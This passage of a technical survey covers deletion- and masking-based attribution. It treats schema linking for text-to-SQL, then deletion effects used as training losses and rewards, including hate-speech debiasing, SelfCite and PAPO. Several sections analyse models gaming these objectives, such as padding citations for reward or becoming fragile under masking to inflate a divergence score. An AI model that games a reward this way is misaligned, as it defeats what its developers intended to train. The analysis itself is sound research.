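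A larger BERT improved the results on SPIDER-L by 2.5 points for columns and 0.5 for tables, though Liu and colleagues caution that the gain may simply reflect the larger number of parameters. The notes to the paper's released code (SivilTaram, 2023) list an F1 of 84.0 for columns and 85.2 for tables on Spider, slightly above the published figures for the smaller BERT.

Liu and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. It reached a column F1 of only about 40 on SQUALL, well below string matching. They take this as evidence that the links come mainly from pretraining.

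Liu and colleagues got even worse results when they compared the pretrained BERT's vectors directly (second row of the table). Some later work, such as *Proton* (2022), found better ways to extract links from a pretrained model.

Avoiding human alignment labels saves only a modest amount of work. On average, Shi and colleagues' annotators took 33.9 seconds to write a query and another 15.0 seconds to add its alignments, so aligning the roughly 9,000 training questions in SQUALL takes about 38 hours. Adding alignments to only 5% of the training queries, which would take under two hours, raised the accuracy of their parser's answers by 2.5 points. Pseudo-alignment is more valuable where the people who know the database have no time to annotate, or where many queries already exist.

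### Linking names to entities

The same procedure works for entities in a knowledge base. Liu and colleagues took their labels from queries written in SPARQL, a knowledge-base query language. A knowledge base has far too many entities to fit in one input, so an existing search method first selected candidates for each question, and BERT processed them in batches. The system then joined neighbouring linked words into a single name.

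The method reached an F1 of 74.5 on WebQSP, a set of questions with answers in the Freebase knowledge base. A rule that picks the most common entity with a matching name scored 40.4. Two systems trained on human-labeled links, VCG and ELQ, scored 74.7 and 87.4.

Liu and colleagues then applied the systems to a second dataset, GraphQuestions, without training them on it. Erasing-then-awakening scored 42.7, VCG 39.0 and ELQ 58.6. Erasing-then-awakening was comparable to VCG, an older supervised system, but on both datasets it scored far below ELQ, the best one.

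The scoring rule is lenient, which suits a method that erases one word at a time. A link counts as correct if the system finds the right entity and the words it links overlap with the annotated name. For example, linking only "Washington" in "George Washington" to the first US president would count.

### Which links it gets wrong

Liu and colleagues examined 20% of the errors on SQUALL by hand and found four main types:

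| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed link | 43.1% | No link for "points" in "How many points did arnaud demare receive?" |
| Correct, but missing from the human labels | 21.0% | "nation" linked to the column Community |
| Incomplete link | 15.8% | "first" linked to Year without "the" |
| Wrong link | 10.1% | "matinee" linked to the column Performance |

Missed and incomplete links make up well over half of the errors, while plainly wrong links are only a tenth. We would expect this pattern if other words often carry the same information as the missed ones. For example, "how many" and "receive" may be enough for the classifier to predict a column of points, in which case erasing "points" would have little effect. But a high threshold would also cause missed links, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether erasing the missed words lowered the classifier's score only slightly.

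About a fifth of the supposed errors are arguably correct, so the F1 somewhat understates the true accuracy. The same is probably true of the other systems, since they are all scored against the same incomplete labels.

### Writing better SQL with the links

The practical reason for finding links is to write better queries. Liu and colleagues added theirs to two existing parsers, systems that translate questions into SQL. They extended the vector of each word with the vectors of the concepts linked to it:

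q̃ₙ = qₙ ⊕ Σₖ αₙₖ eₖ

The symbol ⊕ means appending one vector to the other. The experiments used the final links, so αₙₖ was 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise. The parser's vector for "youngest" then contains a copy of the vector for age, which should make the parser more likely to choose age when it writes the query.

On Spider's development set, the share of queries that matched the correct one rose from 57.4% to 64.5% with the smaller BERT and from 61.0% to 70.8% with the larger one. The system with the larger BERT scored 65.3% on the hidden test set, close to the 65.0% and 65.6% scored by the best published parsers in the comparison, which had more complicated designs. On WikiTableQuestions, the source of SQUALL's questions, answer accuracy on the test set rose from 51.8% to 53.8%. Shi and colleagues' parser reached 54.1% after training on human links.

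Lei and colleagues started from the same parser, with the same baseline of 57.4% on Spider. Links from a module trained on human labels raised this to between 60.8% and 61.4%, and supplying the correct human-labelled links during the test raised it to 72.4%. The gain from erasing-then-awakening was therefore nearly half the gain from the correct links, and about twice the gain from the supervised module.

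That last comparison is puzzling because the two linkers were equally accurate. One of Liu and colleagues' explanations is exposure bias, which arises when a system trains on correct information but then has to work with its own imperfect predictions. A difference in design may also explain the result, since Lei and colleagues trained linking and parsing together in one network, while Liu and colleagues produced the links first and then gave them to the parser. Giving both sets of links to the same parser in the same way would show whether the pseudo-alignment itself explains the difference in results.

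### Renamed columns

Scores on Spider also depend on how often questions repeat column names, and string matching alone found many of SPIDER-L's links. Pi, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation* by changing the tables but not the questions. In one version, annotators gave columns new names with the same meaning, such as "nationality" for "citizenship". In the other, they added columns that are easy to confuse with the right one, such as a grade column next to a score column.

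The accuracy of the parser that used erasing-then-awakening fell from 70.8% to 27.6% with renamed columns and to 39.9% with added columns. DuoRAT, another parser of the time, fell further, from 69.9% to 23.8% and 36.4%, so the weakness was not specific to links learned from deletion scores.

After the renaming, 85.4% of the column links the system made were still right, but it found only 36.8% of those it should have found. When the words no longer matched, it usually made no link rather than a wrong one. Some of its links, such as "youngest" to age, can't come from matching strings, but much of its success on Spider evidently depended on similar wording.

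Pi and colleagues then gave the parser the correct links. Accuracy rose from 27.6% to 55.7% with renamed columns and from 39.9% to 71.3% with added ones, so poor linking caused most of the lost accuracy. The parser still fell short of the 75.2% it reached with correct links and the original names, especially with renamed columns. It often used a column whose name resembled a word in the question, even when the links pointed to a different one.

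Training on tables with automatically renamed and added columns raised the linker's recall on renamed columns from 36.8% to 50.8% and the parser's accuracy from 27.6% to 35.8%, though a large gap remained. The same training also raised accuracy from 50.6% to 60.4% on a version of Spider that replaces words in the questions with synonyms.

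## Reading word-to-concept links without training

Liu, Yang and colleagues had to train a classifier before they could erase words, because BERT has no built-in output for whether a question mentions the column age. BERT also computes a vector for every column name in its input, so one can instead mask a word in the question and measure how far each column's vector moves. If masking "youngest" moves the vector for age much further than the vector for hometown, BERT has presumably connected "youngest" with age. This method needs no labels and adds no parameters to BERT.

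### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in *Perturbed Masking* to study grammar. Other researchers had trained small networks, called probes, to extract grammatical information from BERT's vectors, but this left it unclear how much the probes had learned by themselves. Wu and colleagues wanted a measurement with no trained parts.

Take the sentence "It closed on Sunday". To measure how much "closed" affects "Sunday", they mask "Sunday" and record the vector that BERT computes in its place, from which BERT would guess the missing word. They then mask "closed" as well and record the vector in the same place again. The impact of word j on word i is the difference between the two:

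f(i, j) = d( hᵢ with i masked, hᵢ with i and j masked )

For d they tried both the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the vectors and the drop in the original word's probability, which is a deletion score for one word's effect on another. A ten-word sentence takes 55 runs of the model, ten with one word masked and 45 with two.

A standard algorithm then turns the table of impacts into a dependency tree, in which every word except one hangs from another word, its head. These are the percentages of words with the right head on two sets of sentences with reference trees:

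| Method | WSJ10 | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, distance between vectors | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, fall in probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| Every word hangs from the next one | 49.5 | 35.0 |

Pretraining clearly matters, but the best result is only seven to nine points above a rule that ignores the words. Some of the shortfall comes from conventions. In "on Sunday", the method chose "on" as the head, while the reference tree has "Sunday", and linguists have defended both. When Wu and colleagues ignored the direction of the links, the lead over the simple rule on PUD grew to 12 points. But on the structure of whole documents, the method did worse than a simple rule (34 against 42). Wu and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what BERT has learned, which is fair, since a bad tree may result from flaws in the method.

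Perturbed masking also has applications outside the study of grammar. *Effective Unsupervised Constrained Text Generation based on Perturbed Masking* (2024) uses it to find the word in a draft with the weakest ties to its neighbours, and then rewrites that word.

### Proton

*Proton*, by Lihan Wang and colleagues, adapts the method to databases. For "Where is the youngest teacher from?", the input is the question followed by the names of all the tables and columns. The program runs the pretrained model on this input and records the vector for each name. It then masks "where", runs the model again and records the new vectors, and repeats this for each of the other words. The seven runs give a distance for each pairing of a word with a column or table.

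This method uses one mask at a time and leaves the column names visible. Wang and colleagues first tried the original form of perturbed masking, which masks the column's name and then a question word as well, and report that it performed poorly. They suspect that the model could not predict a masked name sensibly because a question followed by a list of names is too unlike its training text.

They measure the movement in two ways. One is Euclidean distance. The other is distance in hyperbolic space, which they expected to suit the hierarchies in language better. The program first shrinks each vector h so that it fits inside a ball of radius 1:

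a = tanh(‖h‖) · h / ‖h‖

The distance d between two shrunken vectors a and b then satisfies

cosh d = 1 + 2‖a − b‖² / ( (1 − ‖a‖²)(1 − ‖b‖²) )

The denominator is tiny near the edge of the ball, so distances there are very large. If masking one word turns a vector of length 2 by 10 degrees and masking another turns it by 60 degrees, the Euclidean distances are 0.35 and 2.00, and the hyperbolic distances are 3.20 and 6.62. Both measures rank the second word higher, and they always agree on the order when masking turns a vector without changing its length. But the smaller hyperbolic distance is nearly half the larger one, while the smaller Euclidean distance is about a sixth of the larger one.

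That matters because of the next two steps. The program rescales all the distances for a question so that they run from 0 to 1:

x̃ = (x − min) / (max − min)

The method then links every pair whose rescaled distance is above a fixed threshold. Suppose the distances range from 0.5 to 4.0, with 4.0 for "youngest" and age, 3.2 for "where" and hometown, and 1.5 for "is" and age. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these three become 1, 0.77 and 0.29, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first two. A weakness of this rescaling is that the largest distance always becomes 1, so every question gets at least one link, even if it has nothing to do with the database. And if some other pair had a distance of 8.0, "where" and hometown would have fallen to 0.36 and lost their link.

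The links go to a parser that represents words, columns and tables as nodes in a graph. They supplement the links that the parser already gets from string matching. A link between "youngest" and age, for example, adds a learned signal to the attention between the two.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Spider and two harder versions of it. SYN replaces words in the questions with synonyms, and DK requires knowledge that the question doesn't spell out, such as that "French" describes a citizenship. The figures are the percentages of queries that matched the correct one, before and after adding the hyperbolic links:

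| Parser and pretrained model | Spider | DK | SYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with Grappa | 71.2 → 73.1 | 38.5 → 46.4 | 49.1 → 62.6 |
| LGESQL with RoBERTa | 71.7 → 73.3 | 45.9 → 46.7 | 54.1 → 58.6 |
| LGESQL with ELECTRA | 75.3 → 76.3 | 48.4 → 51.0 | 64.6 → 65.6 |

Links found with Euclidean distance gave most of the benefit, and using hyperbolic distance instead added between 0.2 and 1.7 points. Finding the links added about a tenth of a second per question for LGESQL.

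RAT-SQL gained a lot on the harder versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was not well designed for linking. That would also explain why the strongest parser improved by only 1.0 point on SYN, about ten questions out of 1,034, since a parser that already links well has less to gain from being given links. The study doesn't compare the links with human ones, so apart from some examples, the only evidence that they are right is that the parsers did better with them.

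### Refining the links during training

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Enhanced Text-to-SQL Parsing via Iteratively Learning Schema Linking Graph*, start from the masked links, which they compute with Euclidean distance, as *Proton* does. During training, the parser also learns a similarity score between words and columns, and keeps only the best word for each column. The final strength of a link is 0.2 times the masked value plus 0.8 times the learned one. An extra training term rewards links to the columns and tables in the correct query. Erasing-then-awakening uses the same labels, which need no extra annotation.

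On Spider, the method reached an F1 of 86.2 for columns and 88.2 for tables, 3.7 and 5.1 points above erasing-then-awakening. This score mainly measures whether the system found the right column, and much less whether it linked the right word to that column. Most of the quality came from training, and the links overtook string matching only after about 45 of the 200 passes through the data. For "Show the ages for all French musicians", the masked links included the age column and the singer table but missed the link between "French" and country, which appeared later.

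Removing parts of the system gives a less flattering picture of masking:

| Links given to the parser | Spider | SYN | DK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked and learned | 75.8 | 62.2 | 50.0 |
| Learned only | 75.0 | 60.2 | 48.5 |
| Masked only | 74.6 | 60.7 | 48.7 |
| None | 73.4 | 61.2 | 49.3 |

On both harder versions, masked links alone were slightly worse than no links. The differences are only a few questions, so they may be chance, but there is no sign here of the large gains RAT-SQL had. The reported baselines also differ between papers. Liu, Hu and colleagues list LGESQL with ELECTRA at 60.0 on SYN, while *Proton* lists it at 64.6. That gap is several times the improvement *Proton* reports for that model, so I would not rank the two methods on these figures.

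Liu, Hu and colleagues also gave the parser perfect links, which raised its accuracy on SYN from 62.2% to 80.1%. When they told it only which columns and tables the query needed, and not which words referred to them, accuracy was 79.5%. So nearly all the benefit of the links for writing queries came from identifying the right columns and tables.

### A moved vector and a fallen confidence

The fall in a model's confidence and the distance a vector moves can rank words differently, because an output usually depends on only some aspects of a vector. Suppose each column's vector has two numbers, and a classifier uses the first as its log-odds. The vector for the column "age" starts at (2, 0). Masking "is" moves it to (2, 3), and masking "youngest" moves it to (0.5, 0). The distances are 3 and 1.5, so "is" looks twice as important. But the classifier's probability stays at 0.88 when "is" is masked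 and falls to 0.62 when "youngest" is masked.

In perturbed masking, the vector is at a position where the model has to predict a missing word, but in *Proton* the column's name is visible, so the prediction there is easy and may not change however far the vector moves. A distance also doesn't distinguish support from opposition, and neither do the scores from Jacobian Scopes. Masking "is" may disturb the vectors of all the columns by damaging the sentence. Subtracting each word's average movement over all the columns would be a simple correction, but *Proton* rescales the whole table at once, which doesn't remove the disturbance.

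However, the movement of a concept's vector is a more sensitive measure than the fall in its confidence. In "What is the age of the youngest teacher?", the confidence for age may not fall when either "age" or "youngest" is deleted, but its vector may still move both times. Greater sensitivity may also be why distance outperformed the fall in probability by 5.9 and 7.6 points in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A word's probability can be near zero before and after a second mask, even if the model's predictions have changed considerably.

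If deleting a word moves a column's vector, that is therefore good evidence that information from the word reached the column's representation, but weak evidence that the model uses it. It would be sensible to shortlist word-column pairs by how far the vector moves, then check whether deleting the word changes an output.

### Labels and extra parameters

Wang and colleagues make two objections to erasing-then-awakening. The first is that it needs human-made labels, which most tasks lack. This objection is weak for text-to-SQL, because the labels come automatically from the correct queries, and the parsers that receive *Proton*'s links train on those queries too. It matters more for a new kind of task, or for a database that nobody has written queries for.

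The second is that trained parameters may obscure what the pretrained model had represented. Liu, Yang and colleagues partly addressed this with a random-weправа control, in which the extra modules did badly without pretraining. The modules may still have learned part of the links, though, and the control doesn't measure how much. *Proton*'s links avoid this problem, but the main evidence for their quality has it too, because that evidence comes from parsers with many trained parameters of their own.

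### Choosing columns with large language models

Schema linking in 2025 and 2026 mostly means choosing which tables and columns to put in a large language model's prompt. *DeepEye-SQL* combines three common ways of doing this. One asks the model for the relevant columns. Another has it draft a query from the full schema and keeps the columns the draft uses. The third searches the stored values for matches with the question.

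For very large databases, the model often works as an agent. *APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the model plan the query without column names, discard columns that look irrelevant, and run small queries to see what the remaining ones contain. This helps when column names are opaque. If the ages are in a column called "c17", masking "youngest" is unlikely to reveal the link, because nothing in the name suggests age.

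Several different queries can answer the same question, so *EviLink* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sketches up to four and selects columns for each. When there are four sketches, it keeps the columns that all four need, and an agent investigates those that only some need. On the 517 questions of Spider2-Snow, a benchmark of large business databases, EviLink kept every necessary column for 93.0% of questions, using about 117,000 tokens per question. APEX-SQL did so for 80.9% of questions, using 581,000 tokens per question. However, on average only about a quarter of the columns EviLink kept were necessary.

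*AttnLink* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest current method to *Proton*, but it reads attention instead of masking words. It prompts a model to copy out one relevant column name and, before the model writes anything, measures how much attention the last position of the prompt gives to each name. One run scores every column. The version without training needs 400 labelled examples to find the best attention head, one of the many parts of the network that compute attention separately. With a 9-billion-parameter model on BIRD, this version's ranking scored 79.8, where 100 means that every necessary column came before every unnecessary one. Training the attention on correct columns raised the score to 95.95. Song and colleagues describe attention as "an operational rather than causal signal", meaning it is useful for ranking columns whether or not the model's answer depends on it.

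Whether linking still improves the final query depends on the database and the model. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, tested seven open models on BIRD and found that linking did not significantly improve any of them. Keeping only the tables that shared a word with the question lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 by 4.2 points. A better method, which compared meanings, made no detectable difference. Both linkers were simple, and the one that compared meanings kept the whole schema for 42.5% of the questions because the database had no more than six tables. The result is a good reason to skip basic linking on small databases, but it is weak evidence about databases with thousands of columns.

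Other results are mixed. In *BASE-SQL* (2025), linking raised the score by 1.83 points on BIRD but lowered it by 0.51 on Spider, whose databases are smaller. In *X-SQL* (2025), removing the linking component from a system built on a 7-billion-parameter model lowered the score by 7.3%. Bad linking can do harm. Song and colleagues gave one model columns chosen by a simple search method, which missed a necessary column for more than half of BIRD's questions. The model answered 49.3% correctly, compared with 69.1% when it was given columns from their trained linker. They didn't report a result for the full schema, so the comparison doesn't show that linking beats using the full schema.

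None of these systems masks words of the question to find columns, and judging by their descriptions, neither do the other methods that Zheng and colleagues compare with EviLink. One reason is probably the extra computation, since a 20-word question would need 21 runs over a long schema, while AttnLink needs one. Another is that a system that only has to choose columns doesn't need to identify the word behind each choice. Next-token models also present a technical obstacle, because a word affects only the positions after it. If the schema comes before the question in the prompt, masking "youngest" can't change the vector for age.

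## Deletion effects as rewards and loss terms

The newest schema-linking systems may have little use for masking, but other researchers train models on objectives that include deletion effects. Erasing-then-awakening used the effects only as labels. When the effect is a term in the objective, training changes the model to make the effect larger or smaller. This gives developers some control over what the model relies on, but the model can also reach a good score in ways they didn't intend.

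### Penalizing reliance on group names

Hate-speech classifiers often label a harmless sentence as hateful because it contains a word such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black". Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, give the example of a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans, which a fine-tuned BERT labelled as hate speech. They chose 25 group names and added a penalty on their deletion scores:

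L = L₀ + α Σ φ(w)²

L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, φ(w) is the deletion score of the name w in log-odds, and the sum runs over the group names in the post. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.1, a name with a score of 3 adds 0.9 to the loss and a name with a score of 1 adds 0.1, so the penalty pushes the largest scores down most strongly.

Ignoring the names altogether would be a mistake, because some phrases are hateful only when they are about a particular group. Kennedy and colleagues therefore computed φ with Sampling and Occlusion, which averages a word's effect over many sampled contexts. They compared this with penalizing plain deletion scores and with removing the names from every post.

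Their main training data came from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They also ran the classifiers on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the groups, and counted any article labelled as hateful as an error. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later reran most of the experiments, largely with the original code:

| Training on Gab | F1 on Gab | News accuracy | F1, rerun | News accuracy, rerun |
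|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Names removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Plain deletion penalty (α = 0.1) | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Sampled penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Sampled penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

In the original results, the stronger sampled penalty matched word removal on the news and beat it by 3.2 points on hate speech. The plain penalty was hardly better than removal. Kennedy and colleagues' plausible explanation is that the sampled version still lets the classifier use a name in combination with the words around it.

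The rerun supports these results only in part. The weaker sampled penalty again beat ordinary training by about four points on both measures, but news accuracy typically varied by more than that from run to run. On a second dataset, from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues had reported that the stronger penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%. In the rerun, accuracy was 91.9% without the penalty and 90.9% with it. Purohit and colleagues still count the Stormfront improvements among the claims they reproduced, so their tables are more reliable than their stated conclusions.

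A low penalty also doesn't prove that a classifier has stopped relying on mentions of a group. The penalty covers only the listed names, and a name's deletion score can be near zero because another word supplies the same information. Kennedy and colleagues' word rankings show no sign that the classifier shifted to such words. "Mosques" was not on the list, yet it fell 260 places in the importance ranking, while "poisoned" and "blamed" rose.

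*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports that using importance scores as a training signal reduces bias in hate-speech detection, and that the scores still reveal biased predictions afterward. But the scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, so developers who use the penalty should judge the result by the classifier's errors on posts about each group rather than by its importance scores.

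### Rewarding citations

A model that answers questions from a long document can cite the sentences behind each statement. Training it to cite well usually requires annotations from people or from a stronger model. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, replace the annotations with a reward that the model computes from its own probabilities. Let C be the document, E the cited sentences and r the statement. The reward has two parts:

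necessity = ln p(r | C) − ln p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C)

Necessity is the deletion score of the whole citation. Sufficiency is the *ERASER* measure of the same name in log-probability and with its sign reversed, so higher is better. When the two are added, ln p(r | C) cancels:

reward = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C without E)

Suppose a model generates the statement that the youngest teacher is from Leeds, citing that teacher's row in the teacher table. The statement's probability is 0.60 given the whole table, 0.05 without the cited row and 0.50 given that row alone. Necessity is 2.48, and sufficiency is −0.18 because one row can't show that its teacher is the youngest. The reward is their sum, 2.30. If the model could have generated the statement from its weights without the table, any citation would get little reward.

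The formula can reward citing more than a reader needs. If the model cites the entire table, the program removes every row. If the probability of the statement given no rows is 0.04, the reward is ln(0.60/0.04), or 2.71, which is more than the reward for citing only the correct row. Similarly, if two passages contain the same fact and either is enough, citing one earns nothing and citing both earns the full reward.

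Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. First, after the model wrote a response, they sampled ten alternatives for each citation and replaced the original with the one that had the highest reward, leaving the statements unchanged. Second, they trained the model to prefer the improved citations to the original ones, using pairs of responses with the same statements. This training required only 2,000 documents with questions and no human labels, but the starting model, LongCite-8B, had already learned to cite from 45,000 annotated examples.

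They tested the results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement. The average F1 was 73.8 for their own run of LongCite-8B, 77.5 when choosing the best of ten citations, 77.9 after training, and 79.1 with both. The published score for LongCite-8B was 72.0, so their own run is the more cautious baseline. The judge deletes nothing, so the test doesn't simply repeat the reward. However, it measures whether the sentences support the statement, not whether the model used them.

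Training on the preferred citations without a correction went badly. The preferred ones tended to be slightly longer, and the model learned to cite more instead of citing better. Chuang and colleagues prevented this with length balancing. Whenever the original citation was shorter than the preferred one, they added random nearby sentences to the original, so that length no longer distinguished the two. These are the results on HotpotQA, one of the benchmark's five datasets:

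| Training | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LongCite-8B) | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Without length balancing | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| With length balancing | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| With length balancing, four times the data | 75.3 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Training without the correction made the citations worse. In the last row, citations became very long again with 8,000 examples, which suggests that length balancing only delays the problem. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting away from the responses it was trained on. They also excluded any candidate longer than 384 tokens unless it was a single sentence, which rules out citing the whole document.

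There are otherwise limited ways to exploit this reward. The program computes the rewards before training on the resulting preferences, so training mainly affects which sentences the model cites and does not directly reward changes in how the model behaves when sentences are missing.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the picture

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, often after writing out their reasoning. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong answers from such a model and attributed 67% of them to misreading the picture, for example by matching the label x with the wrong side of a figure. Their method, PAPO, rewards the model for answering differently when most of the picture is hidden.

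PAPO builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and a program gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each response then gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight responses are correct, each of the two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct responses and lowers it for every token in the other six. A correct guess gets the same advantage as a correct answer based on the picture.

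PAPO adds three terms to the GRPO objective, which training maximizes:

J = J_GRPO + γ · KL(π ‖ π_mask) − η₁ · H(π) − η₂ · H(π_mask)

Here π is the model's distribution over responses given the question and the full picture, and π_mask is its distribution when a random 60% of the picture's patches are hidden. H is entropy, which is high when a distribution spreads its probability over many outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be written as an average over responses o from the full-picture distribution:

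KL(π ‖ π_mask) = average of [ ln π(o) − ln π_mask(o) ]

The bracket is an ordinary deletion score for the hidden patches, so the first new term rewards a high average deletion score. It applies to wrong responses as well as right ones.

The program estimates the divergence from the sampled responses as u − ln u − 1, where u is a ratio of the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues write the ratio as full over masked, but the standard estimate uses masked over full. Either version is zero when masking leaves the probability unchanged and positive otherwise, even if masking makes the response more likely.

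Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on about 39,000 problems. Using PAPO instead of GRPO raised average accuracy from 47.9% to 49.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy on one test, counting objects, rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for about 60% of its overall gain. Its average gain on the other tests was 1.3 points. In a manual check, errors from misreading the picture fell by 30.5%.

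PAPO's largest reported gain, a relative improvement of 17.5%, is over DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, on the larger model. But that DAPO model had collapsed during training. In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) compared PAPO with a copy of the DAPO model from before its collapse, and PAPO led by only 0.9 points on their tests.

Two other 2026 studies with rival methods also compared PAPO with GRPO. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, tested the released PAPO models and trained a newer one themselves. Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, retrained everything on a smaller set of geometry problems. The studies used different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable:

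| Study | Parameters | GRPO | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 billion | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| | 7 billion | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 3 billion | 43.01 | 45.45 |
| | 7 billion | 50.81 | 51.56 |
| | 8 billion | 58.02 | 58.09 |
| Cho and colleagues | 3 billion | 35.20 | 35.50 |
| | 7 billion | 41.98 | 41.06 |

Researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to tune PAPO carefully, and Cho and colleagues' training data were much narrower. Even so, PAPO's gains in the later studies are small for the larger models. PAPO seems to help, but probably by less than originally reported.

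### The collapse and the entropy terms

The divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it even as its answers get worse. Wang and colleagues found that the outcome depends heavily on γ. The smaller model reached its best average, 49.9%, with γ at 0.02, but its average fell to 34.4% at 0.04. The larger model was more sensitive. When the objective had no entropy terms, it collapsed at 0.02 and its reasoning filled up with unrelated tokens.

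During a collapse, the entropy rose with both the full and the masked picture, so Wang and colleagues penalize both. They compared four remedies on the larger model at γ = 0.02. Penalizing both entropies gave the best average (61.7%), followed by penalizing only the entropy with the full picture (61.1%) and by a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model (60.4%). Penalizing only the entropy with the masked picture delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. At γ = 0.04, even penalizing both entropies was not enough to prevent a collapse.

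Hiding 60% to 80% of the picture's patches worked best, and hiding all of them made collapse more likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the comparison picture is completely black, the model learns to react to having a picture, whatever it shows. Hiding random patches also worked better than hiding the main objects.

The best comparison picture depends on the task. *Q-Hawkeye* (2026) trains models to judge photo quality, and found that comparing a photo with a degraded copy worked consistently better than masking patches. This makes sense because a degraded copy keeps the content and changes only what the model is supposed to judge. *Perception Without Engagement* (2026) applies a similar idea to video by penalizing outputs that don't respond to changes in it. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 36.4 on veridicality, compared with 32.8 for GRPO and 34.1 for DAPO.

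### Weighting individual tokens

Most tokens in a response don't depend directly on the picture. Jiang and colleagues had models describe the picture and then write their reasoning, and measured how much masking the picture lowered the log-probability of each part. It fell by 0.20 to 0.29 per token for the description but by at most 0.05 per token for the reasoning. Removing the description lowered the log-probability of the reasoning by 0.13 to 0.27 per token, so the reasoning depended on the picture mainly through the description.

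PAPO applies its extra term to all tokens alike. Several 2026 methods instead use each token's dependence on the picture to decide how much of the response's advantage it receives. Ye and colleagues compute the divergence between the model's predictions for a token with and without the picture. They compress this with a logarithm and rescale it within each response to a number I between 0 and 1. The token's weight is then

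w = I / τ if I < τ

w = 1 + β (I − τ) / (1 − τ) if I ≥ τ

with τ = 0.4 and β = 2. Finally, they rescale the weights so that they average 1. Suppose a response has four tokens with I equal to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The formula gives weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, which become 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67. If the response has an advantage of 1.73, the last token gets 4.62 and the first gets nothing.

This version averaged 54.7 with the larger Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 53.6 for PAPO, and 46.0 compared with 45.2 with the smaller one. Reducing the weight of tokens that don't depend on the picture helped more than increasing the weight of those that do. *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026) found that training on the picture-dependent tokens alone did worse than training on every token, presumably because the model also has to learn to reason. *PEAR* (2026) combines a token's dependence on the picture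 with its entropy, so tokens the model was uncertain about can also get extra weight.

Jiang and colleagues base the weight of each token in a response's description on the deletion score of the hidden patches, and the weight of each token in its reasoning on the deletion score of the description. The weighting also depends on the sign of the advantage, so dependent tokens get more of the credit in a right response and less of the blame in a wrong one. The method averaged 48.1, 55.0 and 62.3 on the three models in the table above, 4 to 5 points more than GRPO on each. Using the deletion score of the patches for the reasoning as well lowered the averages for the two Qwen2.5-VL models by about a point.

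### Raising the score by becoming fragile

A model can increase the effect of hiding a picture in two ways. It can get more out of the full picture, or it can behave worse when part of the picture is missing. Take a geometry problem in which the next token is either "30" or "60", the picture shows that 30 is right, and masking hides the angle. The divergence for that token might change like this:

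| Model | Probability of "30", full picture | Probability of "30", masked picture | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Reads the picture better | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Guesses worse when masked | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.36 |

The third model is no better than the first on real pictures, but its divergence is seven times as large. If the model kept guessing evenly with the angle hidden, reading the full picture perfectly could raise the divergence only to ln 2, or 0.69, whereas guessing worse with the angle hidden can raise it without limit. PAPO's entropy terms would not discourage such guesses, because a confident wrong guess has low entropy. In the example, the entropy with the masked picture falls from 0.69 to 0.33, which the objective also rewards.

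Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training does the opposite and teaches a model to give the same answer when words are missing. Neither goal is right for every input, because a model should change its answer, or become less certain, when the missing part was essential, and keep its answer when the part was irrelevant. PAPO hides patches at random and rewards a change whether or not the hidden patches were essential.

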